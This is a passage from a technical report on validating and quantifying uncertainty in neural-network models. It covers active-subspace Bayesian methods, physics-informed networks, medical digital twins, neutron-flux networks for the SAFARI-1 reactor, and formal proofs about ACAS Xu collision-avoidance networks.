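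Coveney and Highfield could reply that engineers validate a model for a particular use, and that nobody had validated this one for choosing treatments. That reply preserves the "if" claim but makes validation much harder, because validation would then require evidence about the effects of acting on the model, which a test of predictive accuracy does not provide.

What counts as passing the uncertainty check is also unclear. *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery* (2025) notes that different methods give different uncertainty estimates, and that the spread among several models may reflect the stability of the modeling approach instead of the uncertainty in the data. It concludes that uncertainty quantification cannot replace a wider framework for trust.

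### A million uncertain weights

For a slow simulation with many inputs, such as CovidSim, the main obstacle to measuring uncertainty is the number of runs required. In *Deep Active Subspaces*, Bilionis and Tripathy (2019) explain that the convergence rate of Monte Carlo sampling does not depend on the number of inputs, but the method can need hundreds of thousands of runs. A surrogate model avoids most of those runs but is hard to fit when there are many inputs.

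A single run of a neural network usually takes little computation. The obstacle is instead that nobody knows what range of values to give a weight. An epidemiologist can say that a latent period of three weeks would be absurd for Covid, but no expert can say whether 0.37 is a reasonable value for a particular weight.

Bayesian inference avoids this by learning the ranges from data. The analyst starts with a broad prior distribution over the network's weights, then gives more probability to settings that fit the training data well, which produces the posterior distribution. The analyst then runs the network with many settings drawn from the posterior and uses the spread of the predictions as the measure of uncertainty.

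In a large network, drawing those settings is the hard part. Standard samplers move through the space of weights in small steps, and at each step the program must compute how well the new setting fits the training data. With millions of weights, the sampler would need far too many steps to explore the plausible settings. Approximating the posterior by a bell curve is also difficult, because the curve needs a number for every pair of weights. A million weights would need a trillion numbers, or about four terabytes at four bytes each.

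A deeper problem is that even a tiny network's weights may not be determined by the data. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is a·b·x. If an output of 4x fits the data, the weights could be 2 and 2, 1 and 4, or 8 and 0.5. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable, because no amount of data on inputs and outputs can distinguish these settings. Larger networks have many more equivalent settings. For example, the units in a layer of 50 can be reordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways without changing any output, as long as each unit keeps its connections.

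Someone could therefore be completely uncertain about a and b while knowing exactly what the network computes. Only the uncertainty in the function matters to a user deciding how far to trust a prediction. This weakens the complaint that weights have no meaning, at least as an objection to measuring uncertainty.

### The directions that matter

The active subspace method uses this by searching for combinations of weights that change the output a lot and ignoring those that hardly change it. Engineers developed it for simulation inputs, and Edeling (2023) tested a version on two epidemic models in *On the deep active-subspace method*.

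The calculation starts from the gradient ∇f, a list of slopes that gives the change in the output f per unit change in each weight. The analyst perturbs the weights at random, computes the gradient each time, multiplies it by itself to form a square table of products, and averages the tables:

C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

For the tiny network with x = 1, the output is a·b and the gradient is (b, a). Suppose training gave a = b = 2, and the analyst shifts each weight up or down by 1, so that each is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The averages of a² and b² are then both (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The average of a·b over the four combinations is (1 + 3 + 3 + 9)/4 = 4. The matrix C therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

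The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so the direction that raises both weights equally is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the output along its eigenvector.

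Direct calculation confirms this. Raising both weights by 0.5 changes the output from 4 to 6.25, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes it only to 3.75. An analyst who could study only one direction would choose the one in which both weights rise or fall together.

In a real network the analyst keeps a few directions with the largest eigenvalues, varies the weights only along those, and runs the network with the resulting weights. This reduces a million uncertain numbers to perhaps twenty. The reduction works only if the dropped directions have little effect even in combination, which isn't guaranteed when there are almost a million of them.

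### Tests on real networks

Jantre and colleagues tried 20 directions on small networks that had learned a wavy curve from 50 or 100 noisy points. In all five set-ups, the uncertainty closely matched that from full Bayesian sampling, which is still feasible for networks this small. Results on the five standard datasets were mixed. Their 95 percent intervals covered 92 percent of test cases for concrete strength, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary network. On the other four datasets, their intervals covered between 97 and 100 percent, and the ordinary network's coverage was closer to 95 percent on two of them.

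The method also runs on much larger models. In *Leveraging Active Subspaces to Capture Epistemic Model Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2024), Abeer, Jantre and colleagues used 20 directions for a molecule-design network with 5.7 million parameters. Averaging over the sampled versions improved the network's fit to a validation set of molecules, but the fit got worse when they applied the method only to the part that encodes a molecule's graph.

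Edeling and Coveney's paper of October 2026 is the most direct test of the argument, since Coveney also co-wrote the argument. The two researchers define their matrix at the trained weights and average it over the training examples. They don't need to store the matrix, because an algorithm can find the leading eigenvectors from products of the matrix with single vectors. They also verified the code in the engineer's sense, using a network of 2,701 weights, which is small enough to build the full matrix. The results with and without the full matrix agreed to about eight decimal places.

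They then trained a network with about a million weights to predict the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture. Varying the weights in three directions gave 90 percent intervals that covered at least 90 percent of the calibration data. The 1,000 most influential weights accounted for 95 percent of the sensitivity.

This is relevant to two steps of the original argument. A network's uncertainty can be estimated even though its weights have no meaning, which Edeling and Coveney present as the point of their paper. But they still hold that nobody can meaningfully adjust the weights, even when an analysis has identified the influential ones.

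Edeling and Coveney added directions one at a time until the intervals covered 90 percent of the calibration mixtures. The coverage figure therefore shows that three directions can be enough to reach the target, but not that the intervals would cover 90 percent of new mixtures. The calibration set was also small, with only about 103 mixtures, which leaves a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points.

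They also departed from standard Bayesian practice. Their formula for the variance of the weights along direction j is

σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²),

where λⱼ is the eigenvalue, σ₀² is the variance before seeing any data, and β sets how heavily the data count. Standard practice makes β proportional to the number of training examples, here 927, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney left that factor out. With the standard β, even 50 directions covered only about 60 percent of the calibration data.

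The comparison is slightly unfair to the standard method because the intervals come from varying the weights alone, but the test counts how many noisy measurements fall inside them. More data should reduce uncertainty about the weights but not the noise in a measurement, so intervals that leave out the noise will tend to be too narrow. Without the factor, the intervals stay wide enough to cover the noise, but they no longer show how much the network has learned. In a simpler test, raising the number of training points from 50 to 1,000 left these intervals essentially unchanged.

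The same choice did badly on a network with 1.6 million weights that designs molecules, writing each one as a string of symbols. With its weights unchanged, the network produced 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. Varying the weights in one direction cut that to 6,863, and in three directions to 4,435. With the standard β, the number stayed at about 8,700. Edeling and Coveney call this a sensitivity study and had not expected it to improve the network, whose probabilities were already reasonably well calibrated.

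Much larger networks remain out of reach. In *Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, Flynn, Jantre and colleagues (2026) found that the usual method ran out of memory above about 30 million parameters. By sorting the parameters into random groups that move together, they found active directions for a network with 500 million. But they measured coverage only on networks with roughly 7,000 to 15,000 parameters, where it was close to 95 percent. The largest networks that Coveney and Highfield have in mind are about 2,000 times bigger than the 500-million-parameter network.

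One of these tests also suggests an answer to the complaint that uncertainty analysis cannot guide improvements. Flynn and colleagues left a gap in the training data for a simple curve, and the estimated uncertainty grew there. A developer who saw this would know where to collect data, though not which weight to change. CovidSim's analysts could offer more because they could explain the error, but knowing where to collect data is still more useful than a general call for more.

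### Big AI

Coveney and Highfield propose to build physical knowledge into the models themselves, an approach they call "Big AI". The best-known example is the physics-informed neural network. Suppose a quantity u obeys the equation u″ = s(x), and someone has measured it at a few places. An ordinary network learns only from the measurements uᵢ. A physics-informed one learns by reducing

L = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ (1/M) Σ (f″(zⱼ) − s(zⱼ))².

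The first sum is the usual mean squared error on the N measurements. The second measures how badly the network f violates the equation at M other, unmeasured points zⱼ, and λ sets the balance between the two. The equation therefore constrains the network between measurements, so the network may need less data. The developer can also check the size of the violation, and a large one is a warning even where the true answer is unknown.

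Another option is to generate candidate answers with a network and test them with a simulation. Coveney and colleagues have combined a molecule generator with physics-based calculations of how strongly each molecule binds to its target.

Coveney and Highfield rate physics-informed AI as better than pure AI on interpretability, uncertainty quantification, mechanistic insight and data requirements, but worse on scalability. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Their research agenda calls for benchmarks comparing the two approaches, and for standard VVUQ procedures for machine learning, within one to three years. If there is no agreed procedure yet, a strict reading of "only if" would rule out most of the AI predictions that people already act on.

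Adding a physical equation also does not give a network's weights a physical meaning. Coveney and Highfield want each parameter to correspond to a physical quantity or process. But a physics-informed network has the same kind of weights as any other network, and the equation constrains only its outputs. If the equation is wrong or incomplete, as when a model of a cooled bracket leaves out boiling, the network will learn the mistake.

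The most serious limit of Big AI, which Coveney and Highfield acknowledge, is that it needs well-understood governing equations. They name economics and social systems as fields that may lack them, and much of medicine is in a similar position. Physicists can write down equations for blood flow, but nobody has an equation that predicts which patients will develop sepsis or identifies which shadow on a breast scan is a tumor. For predictions like these, Big AI currently offers little, and the three checks have to work on models fitted to data.

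### Digital twins of patients

A digital twin is a model of one object, such as an engine or a patient's heart, that receives new data from the object and helps people make decisions about it. The idea comes from engineering, and a 2024 report by the US National Academies stressed that digital twins need VVUQ. Coveney and Highfield use medicine as their example, so medical twins are a good test of whether researchers there meet this standard.

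Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, examined 149 studies from 2017 to 2024 whose authors said they had built or evaluated a human digital twin. Only two mentioned VVUQ. Just 18 described a digital twin as the National Academies define it, and many of the rest described models that never received new data.

Two of the 149 studies used the term VVUQ, but the practice was more common. About two-thirds dealt with uncertainty or validation in some way, and a few covered much of VVUQ without using the name. Even the two studies that used the term gave reasons why they could not yet apply it rigorously. One cited the lack of a clear route for VVUQ in the regulatory approval of simulated trials and patients.

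The gap also exists outside machine learning. Tudor and colleagues classed 64 of the models as empirical, meaning fitted to data, 47 as mechanistic and 38 as a mixture. More than half therefore contained some of the mechanism that Big AI would add. Equations make the checks easier to do, but they don't ensure that researchers do them.

Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*, found that journals generally expect some validation of digital twins, but that authors seldom discuss formal verification and often leave out uncertainty quantification. Unlike an ordinary simulation, a twin changes whenever new data arrive, so the model that a doctor consults in June differs slightly from the one that researchers validated in January, and it is unclear how often they should validate it again.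 In 2026, Azamfirei and colleagues reviewed 44 publications on healthcare twins and found that external validation was uncommon and that researchers had rarely tested a twin on patients prospectively.

Tudor and colleagues hold different twins to different standards. Their review includes a group of studies on a system that recommends food and exercise to people with type 2 diabetes, with dietitians working as coaches. They would accept considerable uncertainty there, because a poor recommendation carries little immediate risk and a person can ignore it. They would accept very little in an implanted defibrillator, proposed in another study, that would model the patient's heart, detect a dangerous rhythm and deliver a shock with no human involved.

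## Neural networks that predict neutron flux in a research reactor

Since the late 1980s, nuclear engineers have worked on safety calculations that combine a simulation's best estimate with a quantified uncertainty, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts this approach. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, ask what it would take to treat neural networks in a comparable way. Their realistic example is SAFARI-1, a 20-megawatt research reactor at Pelindaba in South Africa.

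### Copper wires in the core

The operators of SAFARI-1 need to know the neutron flux, the rate at which neutrons cross a given area, at every height in the core. They use it to estimate the reactor's power and the peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. They measure the flux before each operating cycle, which typically lasts three to four weeks. To do this, they slide a copper wire into each of the 32 assemblies that contain fuel and run the reactor at about 1 percent of full power. Neutrons make the copper radioactive, and a detector then counts the decays at 180 evenly spaced points along each wire.

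The procedure is manual and error-prone. Counting takes about five minutes per wire. The copper loses half its activity in 12.7 hours, so a wire that waits two hours to be counted has lost about 10 percent, and the team has to correct for the delay. Wires slip out of position and some points go missing. Random noise in the counts is typically 4 to 6 percent. An operator who sees an odd profile has to decide whether a wire slipped or someone loaded a fuel element in the wrong place, one of the mistakes the measurement should reveal.

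Moloko, Bokov and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of SAFARI-1 Axial Neutron Flux Profiles*, trained one network per assembly to predict the profile that each wire should show, so that operators could compare it with the measured profile. The inputs are the height along the wire and the position of the six neutron-absorbing control rods, which operators record as a single "bank". The output is the detector count at that height. The team had records of 105 cycles from 2009 to 2021 and discarded those with very low counts, which left 86. They used 76 to build the networks and withheld ten. With 180 points per cycle, each network had at most 13,680 examples.

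The networks have a narrow context of use. They predict only the shape of the neutron flux, not its overall size, because the team rescaled each profile to a common average and spread. The shape also depends on how the operators arrange the fuel, which is not an input. The networks can do without it because SAFARI-1 uses a fixed loading pattern. If the operators changed the pattern, both inputs would still look normal, and the predictions could be wrong with no warning. The SAFARI-1 studies propose using the networks to support measurements and simulations, and don't describe any case of operators acting on a prediction.

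### Verification without a known order

Some existing verification methods apply unchanged because the program that trains a network is ordinary software. Engineers can test its components separately, confirm that a saved network gives the same outputs when reloaded, and check the gradients used in training by changing a weight slightly and measuring how much the loss changes.

Tests on problems with known answers also apply to neural networks. Jakeman and colleagues recommend choosing a simple function, generating training examples from it and measuring the trained network's error on new points. The developer can also generate the examples from a model of the same type with random parameters and check whether training recovers that model. For a neural network, comparing predictions is fairer than comparing weights, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function.

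For the bracket simulation, theory predicted the order of convergence, which is how fast the error should shrink on finer grids. Jakeman and colleagues explain that for most networks, theory gives no such rate to check against. There is also no general rule for how much wider or deeper a network should become as the data grow. Training starts from a random point and reduces the error step by step, so it can settle in a poor solution that a larger network or more data will not necessarily improve.

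Developers can still measure how the error changes with the amount of training data. Suppose a network has a test error of 8.0 percent after training on 1,000 examples, 4.1 percent with 4,000 and 3.9 percent with 16,000. The first fourfold increase in data roughly halves the error, which looks like the usual rate for random sampling. The second barely reduces it. The cause could be noise in the test data, a network that is too small, or an unlucky training run.

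To check whether the result was luck, the developer repeats the last run from five random starting points. If the errors range from 3 to 7 percent, the original result was partly luck. If they all lie between 3.8 and 4.0 percent, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the developer can try a larger network next. Jakeman and colleagues would also repeat the training on different samples of the data. They consider a single test-set score insufficient for verification because it doesn't show how the error depends on the amount of data or the complexity of the model. But even with all these runs, the developer can't do the equivalent of Richardson extrapolation, which estimated the bracket's temperature at zero grid spacing.

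The SAFARI-1 team relied mainly on a comparison. They had built an earlier set of networks with different software, a single layer of at most 30 hidden units, and smoothed data from 47 hand-picked cycles. The new networks had several layers and learned from noisier data. The two sets made similar predictions, with errors on the withheld cycles of 5 to 10 percent for the 26 ordinary fuel assemblies and 5 to 23 percent for the six control assemblies. (The error is the root-mean-square difference divided by the average measured count.)

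Agreement between two programs is weak evidence that they are correct, as the National Research Council committee warned. In the control assemblies, both sets of networks failed to reproduce a peak in the flux near the top. So did a Gaussian process, which interpolates between data points and calculates its own uncertainty. The fault was in the data that all three shared.

### Ten withheld cycles

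A network trained on measurements has no separate equations to compare with reality, so Wu and colleagues assign validation to the test set. The SAFARI-1 test set is reasonable because it contains real measurements from ten complete cycles that were not used to train the networks. A random selection of points from all 86 cycles would have been an easier test, because neighboring points on the same wire are similar.

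As with the bracket, part of the disagreement comes from the measurement. Moloko, Bokov and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering and Uncertainty Analysis to Improve the Machine Learning-based Predictions*, put the error from noise alone at 4 to 7 percent. If the noise is independent of the network's error, the squares of the two add up to the square of the total error. If the total is 8 percent and the noise is 6.5 percent, the network's error is √(8² − 6.5²), or about 4.7 percent. The team's "very rough" estimate of the network's error for the fuel assemblies was 3 to 5 percent, so noise accounts for much of the apparent error.

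It could not account for the errors in the control assemblies. In the 2023 study the team smoothed those profiles and ran two clustering algorithms, which sort items by similarity without predefined groups. Both algorithms found two main groups in each assembly. In position C5, for example, 62 profiles fell into one group and 38 into the other. Only one group had the peak near the top, where an aluminum piece joins the fuel to the absorber above it. The groups did not follow the date or the position of the control bank, and knowing one assembly's group was of little or no use in predicting the others'. These findings are evidence against a cause that affected the whole reactor. The team cautiously suggests that operators sometimes put the blade holding the wire in the wrong place.

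If they are right, testing on the withheld profiles could not reveal the measurement errors, because those profiles came from the same wires, handled in the same way, and contained the same errors. A network that perfectly reproduced the profile from a misplaced wire would have scored well. To learn which group matches the actual flux, the team would need evidence from outside these measurements, such as another instrument or a physics simulation. In 2022 they listed a comparison with simulations as future work.

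Instead, they trained separate networks for the two groups. Errors in the control assemblies then fell below 11 percent, apart from a few outliers. But since neither input predicts which group a profile will belong to, an operator would apparently have to measure the profile before knowing which network to use. That works for checking a measurement but not for replacing a missing one. The large errors on the withheld cycles had also prompted the redesign, so those cycles were no longer an independent test of it.

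Jakeman and colleagues recommend choosing validation measures to suit the model's purpose. The SAFARI-1 error is an average over all 180 points, whereas the cladding temperature that matters for safety depends on the peak. They also recommend comparing a model with alternatives, and an obvious one here is the average of past profiles. In the outermost fuel assemblies, noise almost completely hides the effect of the control bank, so a network may improve little on that average.

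### Where the evidence stops

The control bank can travel about 600 millimeters, but at the start of the recorded cycles it was nearly always between 450 and 550. The ten withheld cycles therefore provide evidence about roughly a sixth of the range.

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter of a report for the US Department of Energy, recommends that if a model proves invalid in some regime, its users should confine it to conditions where they have enough evidence that it is valid. They can also run it in "shadow mode", recording its predictions without acting on them, until it qualifies for wider use. They should set the acceptance criteria before testing, and test again after any change to the data, the model or the operating range.

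For SAFARI-1, a line of code that rejects any bank position outside 450 to 550 millimeters would enforce the restriction. The operators would also have to remember that a new fuel-loading pattern counts as a change in operating range, since the software cannot detect the new pattern.

The chapter is mainly about foundation models, very large networks that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The tested range of these models is much harder to define because their inputs may combine text, sensor readings and simulated fields with trillions of values. The National Academies conclude that methods analogous to VVUQ for traditional simulations do not exist for foundation models or do not map directly onto them. They would allow such models in exploratory research and advisory roles now, but would keep them out of reactor control, protection systems and licensing until suitable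 standards exist. They also expect AI to increase the need for physical experiments, which is consistent with the two groups of copper-wire profiles.

### Three ways to get an error bar

Wu and colleagues list five reasons why a network's prediction may be wrong: noisy data, gaps in the data, use outside the range of the data, a badly chosen architecture and the randomness of training. The engineer with the bracket could estimate each source of error separately, but in a network the sources are hard to separate, and usually only their combined effect can be estimated. An ordinary network doesn't provide even that estimate, because it returns a single number for each input, but three methods make it return a spread of values.

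Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest to add. Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorizing their training examples. At each training step the program switches off some of the hidden units at random, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are back on when the network makes predictions. In Monte Carlo dropout the random switching continues, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time. The user runs the network T times, takes the average as the prediction, and calculates the variance as

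σ² = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (ŷₜ − μ)²,

where ŷₜ is the output of run t and μ is the average. The SAFARI-1 team used 20,000 runs.

Developers hope the thinned-out networks will agree where there were plenty of examples and disagree elsewhere. But the spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Suppose an output is the sum of 100 equal contributions, and the program drops some at random and scales up the rest to keep the average the same. If each contribution has a 10 percent chance of being dropped, the spread is 3.3 percent. With a 20 percent chance and the same data, it is 5 percent. Training can partly compensate by adjusting the weights, but the developer still has to check the resulting intervals against withheld cases.

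A deep ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, trained separately from different random starting points. Each network has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², so it predicts how noisy the measurement will be as well as its value. No training example comes with a correct variance attached, so the developer replaces the usual squared error with a loss that rewards a realistic one:

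loss = ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

The first term penalizes stating a large uncertainty just to be safe, and the second penalizes an error that is large compared with the stated uncertainty. If a prediction is off by 3, the loss is 4.5 for a stated standard deviation of 1, 2.3 for 10, and 1.6 for 3, which is the lowest possible loss for that error. The user runs an input through every network and combines the outputs.

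The third method is the Bayesian neural network. The exact posterior distribution of the weights is impractical to compute for all but tiny networks, so the SAFARI-1 team approximated it with variational inference. The developer gives each weight a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, and training adjusts the curve's center and width. The loss again has two parts, one for how badly networks drawn from the curves fit the data and one for how far the curves have moved from the prior. The user then draws sets of weights from the trained curves.

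The shortcut cannot represent relationships between weights when the curves are independent of one another. In the two-weight network with output a·b·x, the data may establish that a·b = 4 without establishing either weight. Narrow independent curves for a and b would then understate the uncertainty about the weights, while wider ones would produce some networks that the data have ruled out.

### Splitting the variance

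An ensemble's total variance has two parts:

σ² = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ)²,

where M is the number of networks, μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance from network i, and μ is the average of the means. The first part is the average noise that the networks expect in the data. The second is their disagreement, which reflects uncertainty about the model.

Suppose five networks predict the detector count at one point on a wire. Their means are 98, 101, 100, 103 and 98, and their variances are 30, 34, 32, 36 and 30. The data part of the total variance is the average of the five variances, 162/5 = 32.4. The average of the means is 100, and the means differ from it by −2, 1, 0, 3 and −2, so the model part is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 4)/5 = 3.6. The total variance is 36, so the standard deviation is 6 and the 95 percent interval is about 100 ± 12.

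The operator can use this split to decide how to reduce the variance. Training on more cycles could remove at most the model part, which is a tenth of the total. Exposing the wire for longer would reduce the larger part, because higher counts have relatively less noise.

Now suppose that the operator asks about a bank position of 300 millimeters, far outside the data, and the networks' means are 80, 120, 95, 130 and 75. Their average is still 100, but the model part of the variance rises to 470. If the stated variances are unchanged, the total standard deviation is about 22, nearly all of it from disagreement among the networks. Users want an ensemble's uncertainty to grow like this outside the data, but it may not, because five networks trained on the same data can give the same wrong answer.

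The two groups of control-assembly profiles show how the split can mislead. Suppose that, at one height in position C5, the group of 62 profiles has a count of 100 and the group of 38 has a count of 60. A network trained on both with the loss above will tend toward a mean of about 85, which matches neither group, and a standard deviation of about 19. The networks in the ensemble may all give nearly the same figures, so almost all the variance will appear in the data part. An operator could then take that part to be irreducible noise, when placing the wire correctly might reduce it.

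Yaseen and Wu (2022), in *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties*, object to the terminology behind this mistake. Machine-learning researchers often use "data uncertainty" to mean aleatory uncertainty and "model uncertainty" to mean epistemic uncertainty. They argue that "data" and "model" describe where an error comes from, while "aleatory" and "epistemic" describe whether more knowledge could reduce it. A slipped wire, for example, causes an error in the data that more knowledge could remove.

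### How the methods compared

Coveney and Highfield argue that such methods are ad hoc and typically underestimate the true uncertainty. The first study found little sign of underestimation on the reactor data. Dropout and Bayesian networks produced very similar 95 percent bands, and only a few measured points fell outside them. In the control assemblies, the bands were wide enough to include the peak that the average predictions missed.

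In 2025 Wu and colleagues added ensembles and compared all three methods on a fuel assembly near the center of the core and another at the edge. The predictions were close to each other and to the measurements, but ensembles gave the narrowest uncertainty bands, followed by Bayesian networks and then dropout. They warn that ensembles may underestimate the uncertainty where the data vary a lot, and that dropout may overestimate it where the data are stable.

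The paper presents these results as plots, without giving the widths of the bands or the share of points inside them. The ten withheld cycles contain up to 1,800 readings per assembly, and a good 95 percent band should include about 1,710 of 1,800. Without that count, readers can't tell whether the ensemble's bands were too narrow or the others were wider than necessary.

The ranking also changes from one problem to another. Yaseen and Wu tested the same methods on networks that imitate two nuclear simulations, one of gas escaping from fuel and one of steam in a reactor's cooling water. The Bayesian networks usually gave the widest bands in these tests. Yaseen and Wu also found that each method typically needed its own architecture and settings to perform best, so a comparison partly reflects how well the researchers tuned each one.

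Wu and colleagues obtained clearer evidence from a problem with a known answer. They generated 1,000 points around the curve x + 0.02x² + 5 sin x for x between 0 and 10, with random noise whose standard deviation rose from 0.1 at both ends to 1.0 in the middle. An ideal 95 percent band would therefore be about ten times wider in the middle than at the ends.

Ensembles came close to that ideal, as did one version of conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval from a model's errors on withheld cases. The Bayesian network's band covered the most points but adapted only slightly to the changing noise. Dropout gave a band of nearly constant width, as did a Gaussian process that assumed the same noise everywhere. Both bands were therefore too wide at the ends and too narrow in the middle.

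A good overall score can hide this failure. With noise like this, a perfectly centered band of ±1.3 would contain the promised 95 percent of all points. It would contain nearly all of them near the ends but only 81 percent at x = 5, where the outcome is least certain. For a user who cared mainly about the middle, the interval would fail almost four times as often as it should.

The criticism that these methods underestimate uncertainty therefore holds for some of them in some places, but the tests don't show that this is typical. The criticism that the methods are ad hoc has better support, since they gave noticeably different answers about the same assembly. All the results are for conditions within the range of the data. Wu and colleagues say that a good method should report greater uncertainty outside that range. A control bank at 300 millimeters would be a much harder test than another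 ordinary cycle.

### Standards in preparation

A broader comparison may come from an international benchmark that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency launched in October 2023. It tests predictions of critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water abruptly stops cooling a hot surface well. Thirty institutions submitted 47 sets of results for the first phase, and the second will include uncertainty quantification as a major task.

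ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, which existed by 2022 (ASME, *Digital Program*) and was due to meet again in May 2026 (ASME, *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule*). Its chair, Joshua Kaizer, is an NRC engineer and one of Wu's co-authors. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* reports that the subcommittee has shifted its priorities to a framework for judging whether a model is credible, and proposes one for models that predict physical quantities. His framework starts from axioms about what must be true of any credible model, and the assessor decides whether the evidence reasonably supports each one.

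Kaizer wants the same framework to work for simulations, which he treats as a special case of data-driven models in which engineers know more than they can learn from the current data. Physical laws would then be valuable evidence, but a model without them could still pass. Coveney and Highfield are less permissive, since they regard the lack of physical meaning in a network's weights as a basic obstacle.

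Neither Kaizer nor Wu and colleagues cite a finished standard from the subcommittee. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) likewise wrote in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions* that evidence for the credibility of surrogates did not yet have a standard form. The NRC has accepted methods for simulations. For machine learning, Wu and colleagues report only that the NRC is considering most of the quality questions they raise, such as whether others can reproduce a model and whether it applies to new conditions. They call their own translation of the three checks tentative and plan to publish a fuller version with measurable criteria.

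## Proofs about an aircraft collision-avoidance network: ACAS Xu

The SAFARI-1 tests measured the networks' errors only on recorded inputs. For some networks, a computer can prove that the output meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range. Computer scientists call this formal verification, and it is the strictest form of the first of the three checks. A standard test case is a set of small networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

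### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and either reports that there is no conflict or advises a turn. Its designers worked out in advance how good each action would be in a grid of possible situations, and stored the scores in a table.

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid cut it to just over 2 gigabytes, with 600 million scores for 120 million situations. Modern memory holds that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). To run on older certified hardware, the table would have to shrink to less than about 120 megabytes.

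Researchers first tried to replace the ACAS Xu lookup table with decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes/no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. Neural networks trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 megabytes. In millions of simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the networks did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, because they smoothed out abrupt changes between the table's grid points.

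Seven numbers describe an encounter. To make the calculation faster, the developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of two of these numbers: the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It outputs five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn and a strong right turn. In the version that researchers verify, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters.

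The networks were an early prototype, and the studies of them report simulations and proofs but no flights. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables and proposes another way to compress them.

### A requirement in numbers

The developers of the tables had tested their system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but any number of tests leaves gaps between the inputs tried. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten requirements as inequalities and tried to prove them. According to one of these, if the intruder is directly ahead and flying toward the aircraft, the network must not report "clear of conflict". Let ρ be the distance in feet, θ the direction to the intruder and ψ its relative heading in radians, and v₁ and v₂ the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet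 per second. The requirement covers every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960.

(A relative heading of π, or about 3.14, means that the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction.) If C is the score for "clear of conflict" and T₁ to T₄ are the scores for the four turns, the network must satisfy

C > min(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

A program called a solver searches for a counterexample, an input in these ranges for which C is less than or equal to every other score. If the solver finds one, the requirement is false for that network, and engineers can examine the input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the requirement.

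### Splitting cases

The hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, so each is either on or off. If the solver assumes a state for every unit, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly find a counterexample or rule one out. The solver must repeat this for the other combinations of states.

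Each extra unit doubles the number of combinations, so n units give 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

However, most combinations never occur for inputs in the stated range, and a good solver avoids checking them one by one. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, temporarily allows units to violate the ReLU rule and repairs them as it searches. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to determine the states of all the others.

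Newer solvers rely more on bounds. Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 2, and two hidden units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output, a + b, must never exceed 2.5.

The simplest method passes the interval through the network one step at a time. Since x is between −1 and 2, a is between 0 and 2. Since −x is between −2 and 1, b is between 0 and 1. The output is therefore between 0 and 3. This bound is correct but doesn't settle the question, because 3 is more than 2.5. The bound is loose because a and b can't reach their maximums for the same x, since a reaches 2 only when x is 2 and b reaches 1 only when x is −1.

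Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x is between 0 and 2, then b is 0 and a is at most 2, so the output is at most 2. The requirement holds in both cases, and the single split avoided the four cases that two units could have needed.

A better bound makes even that split unnecessary. Between −1 and 2, the graph of max(0, x) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so a ≤ 2(x + 1)/3. In the same way, b ≤ (2 − x)/3. Adding the two gives

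a + b ≤ (x + 4)/3,

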